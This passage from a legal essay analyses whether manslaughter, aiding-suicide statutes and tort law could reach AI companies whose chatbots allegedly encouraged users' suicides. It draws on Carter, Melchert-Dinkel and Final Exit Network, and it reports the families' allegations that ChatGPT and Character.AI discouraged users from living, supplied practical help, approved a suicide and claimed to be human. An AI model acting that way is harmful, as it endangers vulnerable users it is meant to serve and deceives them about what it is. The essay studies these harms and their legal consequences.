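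Carter's lawyers tried to stop the prosecution before trial, but in 2016 the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, let it go ahead. Justice Robert Cordy wrote that Massachusetts had never required a physical act for involuntary manslaughter, although the court had never considered a charge based on words alone. He reasoned that constant contact had made Carter's presence "at least virtual", and that her last instruction could have been coercive enough to overcome whatever will to live Roy had, given his fragile state and the pressure she had already put on him. In a footnote on free speech, Cordy found a compelling interest in deterring speech with a "direct, causal link" to a particular person's suicide.

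Carter gave up her right to a jury, and Judge Lawrence Moniz convicted her in June 2017. Massachusetts defines wanton or reckless conduct as intentional conduct that is highly likely to cause someone substantial harm. The defendant must mean to do the act but need not want the harm. Moniz found that Carter's texts between 30 June and 12 July met that definition. He also found that the texts had not caused the death, because up to that evening Roy had researched, prepared and started the attempt himself.

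Moniz based the conviction on what Carter did after Roy got out of the truck. By getting out, Moniz said, Roy broke the "chain of self-causation". Carter knew his fears and the danger, so telling him to go back was a new reckless act, and it caused his death. Because she had put him in danger, she also had a duty to act. She could have called the police or his family, or simply told him to get out again.

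Carter appealed. The *Michelle Carter Appeal Brief* argued that Roy had caused his own death, that the evidence refuted the claim about her instruction, and that nobody had proved a call for help would have saved him. Justice Scott Kafker (2019), writing for the same court in *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter*, upheld the conviction. He found that her text to the friend was sufficiently supported by the death itself, the earlier messages and the two being on the phone during the attempt. He had more difficulty with causation, which he called "incredibly complex" where someone dies by suicide.

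Moniz had never expressly found that Carter coerced Roy. Kafker read coercion into the finding on causation, which in his view included "overpowering the victim's will", and his answer on free speech depends on that reading. He reasoned that manslaughter law is aimed at a course of conduct and has no necessary connection with speech, and that using words did not exempt Carter from it. Her words were integral to the crime, so strict scrutiny was not needed. He added that the conviction would survive strict scrutiny anyway, because the court had punished only pressure that overpowers a vulnerable person's will to live. He distinguished such pressure from general discussion of suicide and from conversations that a dying adult may have with a doctor, relative or friend.

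Moniz had sentenced Carter to two and a half years in jail, with fifteen months to serve and the rest suspended. She began her sentence in February 2019 and left jail early, in January 2020. That month the US Supreme Court declined to hear her case without giving reasons. The state court's decision binds only courts in Massachusetts, because the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case is not a ruling that the lower court was right.

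Legal commentators disagree about the Carter case. *The Innocent Villain*, an article in a University of Michigan law journal, calls the idea of virtual presence unprecedented and too vague to give people fair notice of what is criminal. *Involuntary Manslaughter Conviction from Text Messages and the Virtually Present Defendant* praises the court for charging Carter with what she had really done, causing a death. The complaint about notice seems weaker than the complaint about speech, because Carter had asked Roy to delete their messages and later wrote to her friend that she could go to jail.

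The case of Inyoung You, a Boston College student, might have tested the ruling. Her boyfriend, Alexander Urtula, died by suicide in May 2019, on the day he was due to graduate. Prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter and alleged that she had abused him in tens of thousands of text messages, many telling him to die. Her lawyers released other messages in which she appeared to try to stop him. In December 2021 she pleaded guilty and received a two-and-a-half-year suspended sentence and ten years of probation. Because of the plea, no appeals court decided whether months of abuse can be manslaughter without an order like the one Carter gave.

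### If speaking is the only crime

Carter's lawyers objected that Massachusetts had punished words alone. *Giboney* strengthens the objection. Under that case, words lose protection when they are an integral part of a crime, which requires a crime beyond the words themselves. Roy committed no crime by killing himself, and Carter was miles away and handed him nothing. Without her words, nothing criminal is left, whereas the illegal agreement in *Giboney* would have remained without the speech. As with incitement, the exception would not limit a state that could satisfy it by forbidding the words. In *Melchert-Dinkel*, the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to apply the exception to encouraging suicide because suicide was not a crime in the state.

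Kafker answered that the court was punishing "reckless or wanton words causing death", not words alone. This deals with part of the problem, because Massachusetts applied an old, general crime rather than banning a particular opinion. That crime requires a death and a causal link, so no legislature could use it to silence its critics.

But protected speech can also result in death. Suppose a publisher learns that readers have killed themselves after reading a particular novel, reissues it unchanged, and another reader dies. Kafker's phrase would fit the publisher if a court found him reckless, yet it is hard to imagine a US court upholding a conviction. *Humanitarian Law Project* supports this view, because the law in that case was also general and the Court still asked for a justification when the offence consisted of communicating a message.

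Carter, unlike the publisher, used coercion. She gave an order to a frightened person who depended on her, when he had changed his mind. In Greenawalt's terms, that is closer to the robber's demand than to an argument about whether life is worth living. It is still not quite the same, because he risked only Carter's disappointment by refusing, not being shot.

The history Kafker offered for treating such pressure as homicide is rather thin. In a 1961 Massachusetts case, a husband taunted his wife when she threatened suicide, but he also physically helped her. In *Commonwealth v. Bowen* (1816), a prisoner allegedly talked the man in the next cell into killing himself. The judge instructed the jury that procuring a suicide by advice could be a homicide, but the jury acquitted. Since *Stevens*, the Supreme Court has looked for a tradition before treating a category of speech as unprotected,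 and one acquittal from 1816 is weak evidence of one.

The court's alternative ground is the better one. A state clearly has a compelling interest in keeping a frightened 18-year-old alive, and a rule that punishes only pressure that overcomes a person's will leaves almost all speech about suicide unrestricted. It is hard to think of a narrower rule that would have covered Carter's instruction. Kafker wrote only a paragraph on this ground, and another state's court could accept it while rejecting his use of *Giboney*.

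### The chat logs, if a person had written them

If a human friend had typed what the families say the chatbots wrote, that friend would have learned at least as much from Adam Raine's messages as Carter knew about Roy, and would also have had Raine's trust. The reply that Raine did not owe his parents his survival is uncomfortably like what Carter wrote when Roy worried about his family.

The friend could still rely on Moniz's reasoning. Moniz found messages of that kind reckless but held that they did not cause Roy's death, because Roy was acting for himself until he left the truck. On the same reasoning, the reply about Adam's parents would not count as the cause of Adam's death, because it was sent days earlier, while he was still acting for himself. His parents would have a stronger argument based on the final conversation, in which they allege that ChatGPT was still supplying practical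 information. But Carter also helped with practical planning, and Moniz did not treat that as the cause.

Sewell Setzer's last exchange came much closer to his death, but nothing made public suggests that he had stopped and that the chatbot then told him to continue. In its last message to Zane Shamblin, ChatGPT expressed approval of what he was doing. Approval can matter a great deal to someone who is alone, but it is weaker evidence of an overpowered will than an order to someone who has just stopped.

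A log that matched *Carter* would show a user writing that he had stopped and was frightened, and a reply pressing him to go on. Of the six kinds of output, only pressure at the moment of the act fits. Such a log, if one exists, would be better evidence than the Massachusetts prosecutors had, because it would give the exact words and the time of each message. The prosecutors relied on Carter's own account, two months later, of an unrecorded call.

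Moniz's finding about duty could also help a family, because it supplies the separate duty to act missing in *Taamneh*. Carter had no general duty to rescue Roy, but she acquired one by putting him in danger. Moniz took that rule from *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002), in which two people accidentally started a fire in a Worcester warehouse and did not report it, and six firefighters died. Under this rule, if a chatbot's reply pushes a user towards death, the failure to alert anyone afterwards is more than passive. The argument is much weaker if the chatbot merely changed the subject.

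### Nobody chose the words

Carter decided what to tell Roy, knew whom she was telling and understood what might follow. No person wrote the AI system's replies, so a prosecutor who wanted to charge an AI company would have to show that someone at the company made a reckless decision, or that the company itself was reckless.

Companies can commit manslaughter, but it is difficult to prove that a company had the required mental state. In 2020 Pacific Gas and Electric, a California power company, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), a nursing-home resident had died after leaving the building in her wheelchair, and prosecutors wanted to combine what different employees knew. The Supreme Judicial Court refused, holding that at least one employee must have the guilty state of mind. Under that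 rule, a prosecutor could not prove an AI company's mental state by combining one engineer's knowledge of the self-harm flags, another's knowledge of bad replies and a manager's decision to launch.

*Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), from which Massachusetts courts still take their definition of recklessness, is more promising for prosecutors than *Carter*. Barnett Welansky owned the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub where a fire killed nearly 500 people in 1942. He was in hospital that night, but the court upheld his manslaughter convictions because he had run a crowded club with inadequate exits, some of them locked. An executive who keeps selling a chatbot after reading that it pressures hesitant users to kill themselves has behaved more like Welansky than like Carter, because she has made a decision about safety and has not addressed any user.

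This approach identifies a human defendant, but it has drawbacks. A chatbot, unlike a locked door, is dangerous because of what its replies mean to the person reading them. If the First Amendment covers those replies, the executive can raise it as a defense, as Carter did. The prosecutor also has to connect one user's death to a decision made months earlier about millions of users. Causation was easy to show in Carter's case because Roy obeyed her last instruction at once.

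Massachusetts law also lets a jury find a defendant reckless if an ordinary person who knew what the defendant knew would have seen the danger. Kafker did not need this objective test, because Moniz found that Carter herself understood the risk. Four years later, *Counterman* required proof that a speaker was aware of the risk before he could be punished for threats. If a prosecutor relied on the danger an executive should have seen, the defence would probably argue that speech leading to suicide deserves at least as much protection as a threat. Proof that she did see the danger, such as a test report with her reply attached, would avoid that problem.

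If a court instead accepted that the output is nobody's speech, the prosecutor would not need to rely on *Giboney* or answer the circularity objection. He would still have to show that a human being acted recklessly and prove causation beyond reasonable doubt.

### Manslaughter in the Shamblins' suit

In their civil suit, the Shamblins use the manslaughter statute to argue negligence per se, which means establishing carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a law meant to prevent that kind of harm. They don't need a prosecutor or a conviction, and they need to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities. If they succeed, OpenAI pays damages, but the suit can't send anyone to jail.

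It is unclear how much the negligence per se theory adds. In California, involuntary manslaughter includes killing someone without malice by acting "without due caution and circumspection". Courts require gross carelessness for that, so the family would have to prove much more to establish negligence this way than in an ordinary negligence claim. The usual negligence per se case is much simpler. If a driver runs a red light and injures someone, the injured person can establish carelessness just by proving that the driver ran the light.

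The theory may be more useful against a First Amendment defence. If the output was part of a manslaughter, the family can invoke the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct, citing *Carter*. OpenAI could raise the circularity objection in reply, and it would have a further argument that Carter lacked. Massachusetts had no statute on assisting suicide, but California has had one for more than a century. In *In re Joseph G.* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that a boy who survived a suicide pact was guilty of aiding a suicide, not of murdering the friend who died. OpenAI could argue that a court should not stretch a homicide law to cover facts for which the legislature has created a specific, lesser crime. *Joseph G.* concerned murder, so it doesn't settle the point for manslaughter.

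State officials have so far approached OpenAI mainly through civil law, including the suits that Florida and eight other states filed in 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reported in June that several states had also subpoenaed the company in an inquiry into users' safety. He asked a dozen attorneys general for details but had received no answers, so its scope is unclear. Florida sued after two shootings whose suspects had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. OpenAI said it had cooperated with law enforcement in both cases.

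None of these actions charges a company with a crime over a user's suicide. Prosecutors can investigate without announcing it, and grand juries meet in secret, so there may be an inquiry the public does not know about. A prosecutor who opened one would first want the company's internal messages, because the chat log records what the model wrote but not which employees knew it wrote such things.

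## How statutes against aiding suicide treat words

Most states have a statute against assisting suicide, which Massachusetts lacked when it prosecuted Michelle Carter. In those states, prosecutors can charge a crime specific to suicide, and families can cite that crime in a civil suit. Whether such a statute covers someone who used only words depends on the verbs that define the crime and on which of those verbs the First Amendment allows.

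### Assist, advise, encourage, cause

Assisted suicide is illegal in almost every US jurisdiction. Some states treat it as a form of homicide, some as being an accessory to homicide, and others as a separate crime (Bauman, 2024, *Minnesota's Criminalization of Assisted Suicide*).

The statutes also use different verbs. Georgia punishes only someone who physically helps or physically provides the means, so a person who only sends messages does not violate a law like this. In New York, intentionally causing or aiding a suicide is manslaughter, and it can be murder if the defendant used duress or deception.

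Minnesota and California use much broader wording. Minnesota's statute applies to anyone who "intentionally advises, encourages, or assists another in taking the other's own life" and sets a maximum penalty of 15 years in prison and a $30,000 fine. Section 401 of California's Penal Code makes it a felony if someone "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages" another person's suicide, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* (2025). The only exception is for people who comply with the state's law on assisted dying for the terminally ill. The three verbs date from the 1870s, as the history note in Justia's *CA Penal Code § 401* (2016) shows.

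Read literally, the Minnesota and California statutes cover a friend who tells a suicidal person that she understands and would do the same. Minnesota judges struck out two of the three verbs in their statute, while California judges kept all three but interpreted them narrowly.

### The man who posed as a suicidal young woman

William Melchert-Dinkel of Faribault, Minnesota, looked for suicidal people on internet forums. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), he posed as a depressed and suicidal young female nurse. He won people's trust, encouraged them to kill themselves, falsely promised to die too, and tried to persuade them to let him watch by webcam.

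Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old living in Coventry, England, had been ill for years. In July 2005 he asked a practical question on a forum, and Melchert-Dinkel replied with instructions. Drybrough wavered for the next three weeks. In his last message he wrote that he got scared, that he kept hoping things might change, and that he was "just not there yet". He killed himself four days later.

In March 2008, Melchert-Dinkel wrote to Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Ottawa, Canada, who soon told him she had her own plan for suicide. He repeatedly tried to talk her into a different plan and told her he wished they could both die that day. She died within the week, in the way she had planned.

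Police traced the conversations to Melchert-Dinkel's computer. He blamed his daughters, then confessed. To preserve his right to appeal, he let a judge decide the case on agreed facts, and the judge found that he had "intentionally advised and encouraged" both deaths. The judge made no finding on whether he had assisted in either suicide, and that omission became important on appeal.

An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2012. It reasoned that the messages were integral to harmful conduct, because Minnesota policy opposes suicide even though it is legal. The Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed two years later. The state had repealed its law against suicide in 1911, and the US Supreme Court has never extended the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct to speech integral to conduct that is harmful but legal. The state also could not rely on a violation of the aiding-suicide statute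 itself as the crime, because that argument is circular. The incitement exception did not apply because suicide is not a lawless act.

Minnesota also argued that the messages were fraud. Melchert-Dinkel had lied about being a young woman and about planning to die himself. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court had struck down a law against lying about military medals, and four of the justices reasoned that a lie does not lose protection just because it is a lie. Fraud usually means lying to get money or something else of value, and the Minnesota justices could not see that Melchert-Dinkel had gained anything of that kind.

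A chatbot company is in a weaker position than he was on that last point. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's characters insisted they were real people, and a company that sells subscriptions gains from users who believe this. But a fraud claim would still require that someone at the company intended to deceive users, and it would punish the pretence rather than the encouragement.

The justices added in a footnote that encouragement of suicide might fall within a historical category of unprotected speech that no court has yet recognised. They did not consider this possibility because nobody had argued for it.

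### Why "assists" survived and "encourages" did not

Because no exception applied, Minnesota had to satisfy strict scrutiny. The justices readily accepted that preserving life is a compelling interest, citing a mental-health group's figure of more than 38,000 suicides in the United States in 2010. They then examined the law verb by verb to decide whether it was narrow enough.

The Minnesota Supreme Court read "assists" to mean giving a person what he needs to kill himself. That excludes expressing a moral view and giving general comfort or support. Some speech still counts, such as instructions on how to do it, because "speech alone may also enable a person to commit suicide". The statute refers to assisting "another", so the help must be aimed at a particular individual, and the ban does not cover a book or a public debate. The court was satisfied that, with these two limits, the ban reached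 only the most direct links between speech and a death.

The other two verbs, "advise" and "encourage", have looser meanings. The justices used a dictionary that defined advising someone as informing him, and encouraging him as giving him "courage, confidence, or hope". Neither verb requires a causal connection with a suicide. Prosecutors could use them against people who had discussed suicide in general terms with a friend or in a small group. The justices regarded support for suicide, however distasteful, as a view on a matter of public concern. They removed both verbs from the statute and sent the case back for a decision on whether Melchert-Dinkel had assisted anyone.

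The court's treatment of "encourages" is less convincing than its treatment of "assists". It interpreted "assists" narrowly but gave "encourages" its broadest meaning. The word "another" applies to all three verbs, so if it keeps "assists" from covering public discussion, it should do the same for "encourages". The court could also have read "encourages" to mean pressing a particular person to go through with suicide, and asked whether a ban on that would be constitutional. Since nobody has tested such a law in Minnesota, the decision is stronger authority against a ban on every encouraging remark than against a ban on targeted pressure.

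The Minnesota decision's approach to speech has also held up well. Unlike the lower courts in *Chiles*, the justices treated talk as speech from the start and applied strict scrutiny.

Justice Alan Page agreed that two verbs had to be struck from the statute but dissented from the decision to send the case back. He took assisting to mean concrete acts, such as handing over materials. If instructions count as assistance, he argued, then "assists" means much the same as "advises", which the court had just struck out, and a law that covers pure speech might reach books describing how people had died. The majority replied that a book is not directed at an individual. That answers his concern about books, but it does not explain how telling someone how to do a thing differs from advising him about it.

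### Helping Drybrough, merely encouraging Kajouji

The trial judge then convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and of attempting to assist Kajouji's. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the first conviction and reversed the second in *State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2015). The opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, but it is one of the few attempts to apply the distinction between encouraging and assisting suicide to actual chat logs.

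The defence argued that Drybrough had already decided on suicide, that somebody else had given him similar instructions, that four days had passed since his last message, and that nothing proved he had followed Melchert-Dinkel's advice. The court rejected all four points. Drybrough had been considering alternatives, and had told someone that he was "not at all practical" and hoped for step-by-step guidance. Melchert-Dinkel's help did not have to be the only cause. The delay did not matter because imminence is part of the test for incitement, while the statute requires only a "direct, causal link".

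This treatment of time helps a family suing over a chatbot. Help that a user received days before he died may come too early to meet *Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement but still count as assistance.

The ruling on Kajouji is much less helpful to them. Prosecutors argued that Melchert-Dinkel had given her what she needed, including a confidant, a suicide partner and strength. He had answered her questions, made a false pact with her and praised her decision. The judges thought he had meant to assist her, but she had not followed his suggestions, and he had given her far less detail than he gave Drybrough. They classed the rest of what he told her as encouragement, advice and general comfort, which the state could no longer punish.

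So a man who spent days urging a 19-year-old to die committed no crime against her under this statute. It seems odd to draw the line there. Drybrough could have found the instructions elsewhere, and did, but a friend who shared his despair and waited for him was harder to replace. Encouragement may often do more than information to bring about a death. The Minnesota Supreme Court based its line on the dictionary meanings of the verbs, and read only "assists" as requiring a direct causal link to the death. It cited no evidence that encouragement does less harm.

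Which words can support a charge depends on the state. In *Carter*, the conviction rested on Carter's last order to Roy, not on her earlier help with planning. Under Minnesota's aiding-suicide statute, that help would be the better basis for a charge, and the order might not support one at all.

Melchert-Dinkel served almost six months in jail, according to KROC News' *State Appeals Court To Reconsider Assisted Suicide Case*.

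### Final Exit Network

The defendant in Minnesota's other leading case, Final Exit Network, is a Georgia non-profit company that campaigns for a right to die and provides what it calls exit services to members who pay $50 a year. Applicants must be mentally competent and have an incurable condition that causes intolerable suffering. Volunteers interview them, a medical director approves or refuses each request, and a volunteer guide visits approved applicants.

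Doreen Dunn was 57 and had suffered chronic pain for about ten years when she applied to the network in January 2007. It approved her, referred her to its written and filmed instructions, and sent a guide to see her. In May the guide and the medical director sat with her while she died. Neither touched the equipment, though the director testified that they would have told her how to correct a mistake. Afterward they removed the equipment, as she had asked, and a medical examiner recorded a natural death. How she died became known because investigators in Georgia seized the network's files in an unrelated inquiry.

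At the trial in 2015, the two sides disagreed about how the judge should define "assist" for the jury. The network wanted the judge to require "tangible physical assistance" and to say that instruction alone was not enough. The judge instead told the jurors that words were enough if the network had directed them specifically at Dunn and they enabled her to take her life. The network had not assisted her if it had "only expressed a moral viewpoint on suicide or provided mere comfort or support". The jury convicted the network under these instructions.

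In the Minnesota Court of Appeals' *State of Minnesota vs. Final Exit Network, Inc* (2016), the network argued that the state was banning one source of information and leaving others alone, since anyone could lawfully read in a book what it had told Dunn. This objection applies to any law of this kind, and the US Supreme Court had faulted California's video-game law for the same reason. The appeals judges answered that help directed at one person differs from general publication, and that the network remained free to campaign and to comfort its members. They also considered themselves bound by *Melchert-Dinkel*, so their agreement adds only limited support to that decision.

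The court fined the corporation $30,000 and ordered it to pay Dunn's funeral expenses, according to MPR News' *Minnesota assisted-suicide conviction upheld for Final Exit* (2016). Final Exit Network (2016) pointed out that nobody could go to prison because only the corporation had been tried and convicted. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2017.

The network then sued in federal court to stop Minnesota from using the statute against speech without physical help. In *Final Exit Network, Inc. v. Ellison* (2019), Judge Nancy Brasel of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that the network and two of its guides had a real reason to fear prosecution, but dismissed the suit. The network tried again in May 2021, after police began investigating a death in Columbia Heights. Final Exit Network (2021) argued that other states require conduct before they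 convict anyone of assisting a suicide. In FOX 9's *Legal battle brews over Minnesota's assisted suicide statute*, a lawyer not involved in the case said he did not think there had been a crime. Minnesota's rule was unchanged in 2024, when Bauman criticised it as unique in reaching "mere speech".

### California's narrower reading of section 401

California's section 401 matters more to the families than Minnesota's law because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and the coordinated cases are there. Section 401 still includes the words "advises" and "encourages", but California judges have required more than either word suggests.

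In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued Osbourne and his record company, arguing among other things that they had broken section 401. The court held that the statute requires specific intent that a particular person kill himself and direct participation in bringing that about. Osbourne had never heard of their son, and an artist who records a bleak song and sells it to the public meets neither requirement.

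Another California court, in the juvenile case *In re Ryan N.* (2001), also treated the statute as a ban on taking part in a specific suicide. A state court repeated the point in 2015, when it rejected a request by terminally ill patients and a doctor to rule that section 401 did not apply to prescribing drugs for the patients to end their lives. The court explained that California judges require "something more than mere verbal solicitation". A report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2020) quotes this passage.

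It is unclear how much more is required. The classic example is supplying the means of death, but the cases don't limit the crime to supplying objects, and the statute still contains the word "advises". Someone who gives a particular person detailed guidance, wanting him to use it, has arguably participated in his suicide as directly as someone who hands him a tool. A chatbot's reply also avoids one of the objections in *McCollum*, because it responds to one user and to what he has just written. The other objection, lack of intent, remains.

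If a judge adopts the narrow reading of section 401, much of the encouragement alleged in the complaints falls outside the statute. If a family asks the judge to apply the statute's verbs literally, OpenAI can cite *Melchert-Dinkel* and argue that a ban on advising and encouraging suicide is unconstitutional. The families' safest course is probably to accept the narrow reading and rely on their allegations of practical help.

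### Four claims of negligence per se

Four of the families suing OpenAI use section 401 to establish negligence. They are the families of Zane Shamblin, of Texas; Amaurie Lacey, 17, of Georgia; Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida; and Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon.

Under the negligence per se rule in California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the death, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of event, and the victim belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect. When someone dies by suicide after receiving help, the last two conditions are plainly met. The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

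The first condition is the difficult one. Section 401 applies only to people who act deliberately, so to show that OpenAI was careless, the families must prove that it deliberately helped or encouraged a suicide. If they could prove that, they would hardly need a presumption of carelessness.

The claims may still help the families, because section 401 is evidence that California's legislature has long regarded encouraging a suicide as wrong, and a jury may find that persuasive. But the claims do less to defeat a First Amendment defence than the Shamblins' separate claim based on manslaughter. If the only crime is the advice itself, a family that invokes the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct is making the circular argument that the Minnesota Supreme Court described.

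None of the four lived in California, so OpenAI could also argue that their own states' laws apply, and Georgia's law requires physical help. The families can answer that the company made its decisions in San Francisco. Minnesota prosecuted Melchert-Dinkel for deaths in England and Canada because he had typed his messages in Faribault, though no one in that case had to choose between two states' laws.

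No judge had ruled on any of the four claims by early December 2026.

### Information for a user who asks

Drybrough asked for instructions, and Dunn applied for help and paid a membership fee. Neither request protected the person who answered, which makes sense because assistance normally goes to someone who wants it. A company can't defend a harmful reply just by showing that the user asked for it.

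The Minnesota courts do require that the help be aimed at a particular person. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how a character in a Victorian story might have died, and has given no hint that he is thinking of himself. The reply goes to one account, but in substance it resembles a page in a library book. If the same question comes from a user who has written every night for a month that he wants to die, even an identical reply is much closer to what Melchert-Dinkel sent Drybrough, because it responds to a particular person's known need.

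The harder case is a user who has said he wants to die and then, when the chatbot refuses, says he is asking for a story. A friend would probably not believe him. A company could say that its system accepted this explanation, but that excuse gets weaker the more of the conversation the system had access to.

Under the Minnesota test, words count as assistance if they supplied what the person needed to kill himself. ChatGPT allegedly offered to draft a farewell letter for Adam Raine. That was practical help in the everyday sense, but a Minnesota court might well class it with comfort and support, because nobody needs a farewell letter to kill himself.

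The table applies the three laws to the six kinds of output, as if a person had written each reply to one user and wanted him to die. The last column covers English law, discussed later, which punishes encouragement itself.

| Kind of output | Minnesota ("assists") | California (section 401, as narrowed) | England (Suicide Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General discussion of suicide | No | No | Rarely |
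| Approval of it in the abstract | No | No | Possibly |
| Encouragement of one person | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Pressure at the moment of the act | Probably not | Arguable | Yes |
| Practical help | Yes, if it enables the suicide | Probably, if it is direct enough | Yes |
| Failure to interrupt or refer | No | No | Rarely |

### Who acted deliberately?

The assumption behind the table, that a person wrote the words, is false for an ordinary chatbot's reply. ChatGPT is not a "person" under section 401 of California's Penal Code, but OpenAI is, because the Code defines the word to include corporations. Final Exit Network's conviction shows that a corporation can be guilty of assisting a suicide with words.

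But the network's guilt depended on what people in it did and knew. Its medical director read Dunn's file, approved her request and was in the room when she died, so he knew whom he was helping and what she meant to do. When ChatGPT replied to the four users, nobody at OpenAI appears to have known this about any of them.

Minnesota defines intent a little more broadly than that comparison implies. A defendant acts intentionally if he wants the result or believes that his act, if successful, will cause it. A manager who kept selling a chatbot after learning that it gives suicidal users instructions would believe that some of them might use them, but it is a stretch to say she believed that keeping it on sale would cause a particular person's death. Her state of mind looks like recklessness, which neither statute covers.

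Minnesota's law survived strict scrutiny because it is limited to words directed at an individual. That requirement is also a problem in chatbot cases, because the program tailors the words to each user, while the employees, who can have intent, make decisions that apply to all users at once. A prosecutor would have to combine the program's tailoring of words to one user with an employee's state of mind, and no US court has yet allowed that in a suicide case.

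### Encouragement as a crime in England

In England, section 1 of the Suicide Act 1961 abolished the crime of suicide, and section 2 created a new offence. Under the current section 2, a person is guilty if he does something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide and intends it to do so. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The offence does not require a death or even an attempt, and the offender need not know or identify the person he encourages, so a post addressed to any reader can be enough. Prosecutions need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who weighs matters such as whether the suspect acted out of compassion.

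Under that law, the difference between Drybrough and Kajouji would not matter. Melchert-Dinkel's messages to Kajouji were capable of encouraging suicide and he intended them to do so, which would be enough even though she ignored his advice. The First Amendment does not apply in England. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression there, but it allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate for purposes such as protecting health and the rights of others.

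The English offence still depends on intention, so it covers a man who sets up a chatbot to talk someone into suicide, but does not obviously cover a company whose chatbot does so against the company's wishes. A company's guilt in English law generally depends on the state of mind of someone senior in the company.

Parliament dealt with part of that gap through regulation. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain services to assess and reduce the risk that users will meet illegal content, and it lists encouraging or assisting suicide as a priority offence. A company can break these duties without intending anyone's death. When a service decides whether a bot's text is illegal content, the Act requires it to consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. US courts have no equivalent rule, though the rule is of little help when that person plainly did not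 want the bot to encourage or assist suicide.

As passed, the Act mainly covered search engines and services where users can encounter one another's content. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that this included sites where people share chatbots they have made, such as Character.AI, and chatbots that search several websites. The Act largely did not cover chatbots that only talk to one user at a time and have no search or sharing, and ministers have since said they want to close that gap.

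## Whether a lawsuit targets the design or the words

The aiding-suicide statutes apply only to people who act deliberately, so they do little about a company that knew its chatbot was dangerous but didn't want anyone to die. Tort law, under which an injured person or a bereaved family can sue for damages, covers more, because the main claims in the families' suits require no intent to harm. The families' lawyers usually frame these claims as complaints about how a company built its chatbot, and the companies reply that they are really about what the chatbot wrote.

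### Claims that need no intent

To win a negligence claim, a family has to prove that the company owed the user a duty of reasonable care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the death. A design-defect claim concerns the product instead. As the Raines' *First Amended Complaint* sets out, California treats a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's danger outweighs its benefits. A failure-to-warn claim requires that the maker did not disclose a danger it knew about or could have discovered with the science of the time.

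The Raines make the design and warning claims twice, once as strict product liability and once as negligence. Strict liability suits them better because OpenAI can't defend itself by showing that it took care. If a judge accepts OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, the negligence claims remain. The Raines have to prove a state of mind worse than carelessness only to win punitive damages, for which they allege "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors.

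*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) reports that one tracker had counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers by August 2026. Tyler Tone, who writes for FIRE, expects broad liability to make chatbots less useful. An AI developer can't check each sentence in advance, as a newspaper can, so it would probably stop its chatbot from discussing whole subjects.

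The families avoid the intent requirement only if their claims do not punish protected speech. Justice Sotomayor wrote in *Mckesson* that negligence is not enough to punish such speech. Calling a claim a design claim therefore helps a family only if the claim actually targets the design rather than the words.

### Songs, games and a guide to mushrooms

In 1988 two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to identify wild mushrooms. The book was wrong about the ones they picked and ate, and both needed liver transplants. They sued its American publisher for selling a defective product and for failing to check the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that product liability law, which it described as "geared to the tangible world", can cover a book's paper and print but not its ideas. In Tone's illustration, a reader could sue over a binding that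 exploded because nobody would have to judge the text. The court also refused to require publishers to investigate what they print, citing "the gentle tug of the First Amendment".

*Winter* is a smaller obstacle for the families than it looks. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, whereas OpenAI built the system that composed the replies. To explain why other judges had treated aeronautical charts as products, the court compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about using a compass. It added that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was meant to do. The court did not need that remark to decide the case, but it fits an allegation that a safety feature stopped working.

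Sheila Watters sued TSR, the maker of Dungeons & Dragons, after her son, a devoted player, killed himself. She alleged that he could no longer tell the game's fantasies from reality, which is close to what Garcia later alleged about Sewell. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a different appeals court ruled against her. It feared that the only way to keep the game from every "mentally fragile" player would be to stop selling it. But TSR did not know how people were playing the game after it was sold. OpenAI's software processes every message, so the company has options short of withdrawing the product from everyone.

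The parents in *McCollum v. CBS*, who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song, also sued for negligence. The California court refused to make performing artists limit their work to avoid affecting troubled listeners. Other judges have rejected negligence claims over a nursing textbook, a metalsmithing manual and diet advice, as Tone recounts.

The family in *Estate of B.H. v. Netflix* (2022) tried to avoid these decisions. They sued Netflix, whose series *13 Reasons Why* depicts a teenager's suicide, after their daughter took her own life. Their lawyers argued that the claim concerned Netflix's failure to warn and its use of data about individual viewers to steer vulnerable children towards the series, not the show itself. A federal judge in California rejected this argument, writing, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

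### When words did lead to liability

The best precedent for the families is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), which arose from a radio contest. In 1970 a Los Angeles station owned by RKO General had a disc jockey drive around the area while it broadcast hints about where he was heading and offered cash to the first listener to find him. Two teenagers in separate cars raced after him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced Ronald Weirum's car off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because a dangerous chase was a foreseeable result of the broadcasts. The court spent only a few lines on the First Amendment, which it said does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

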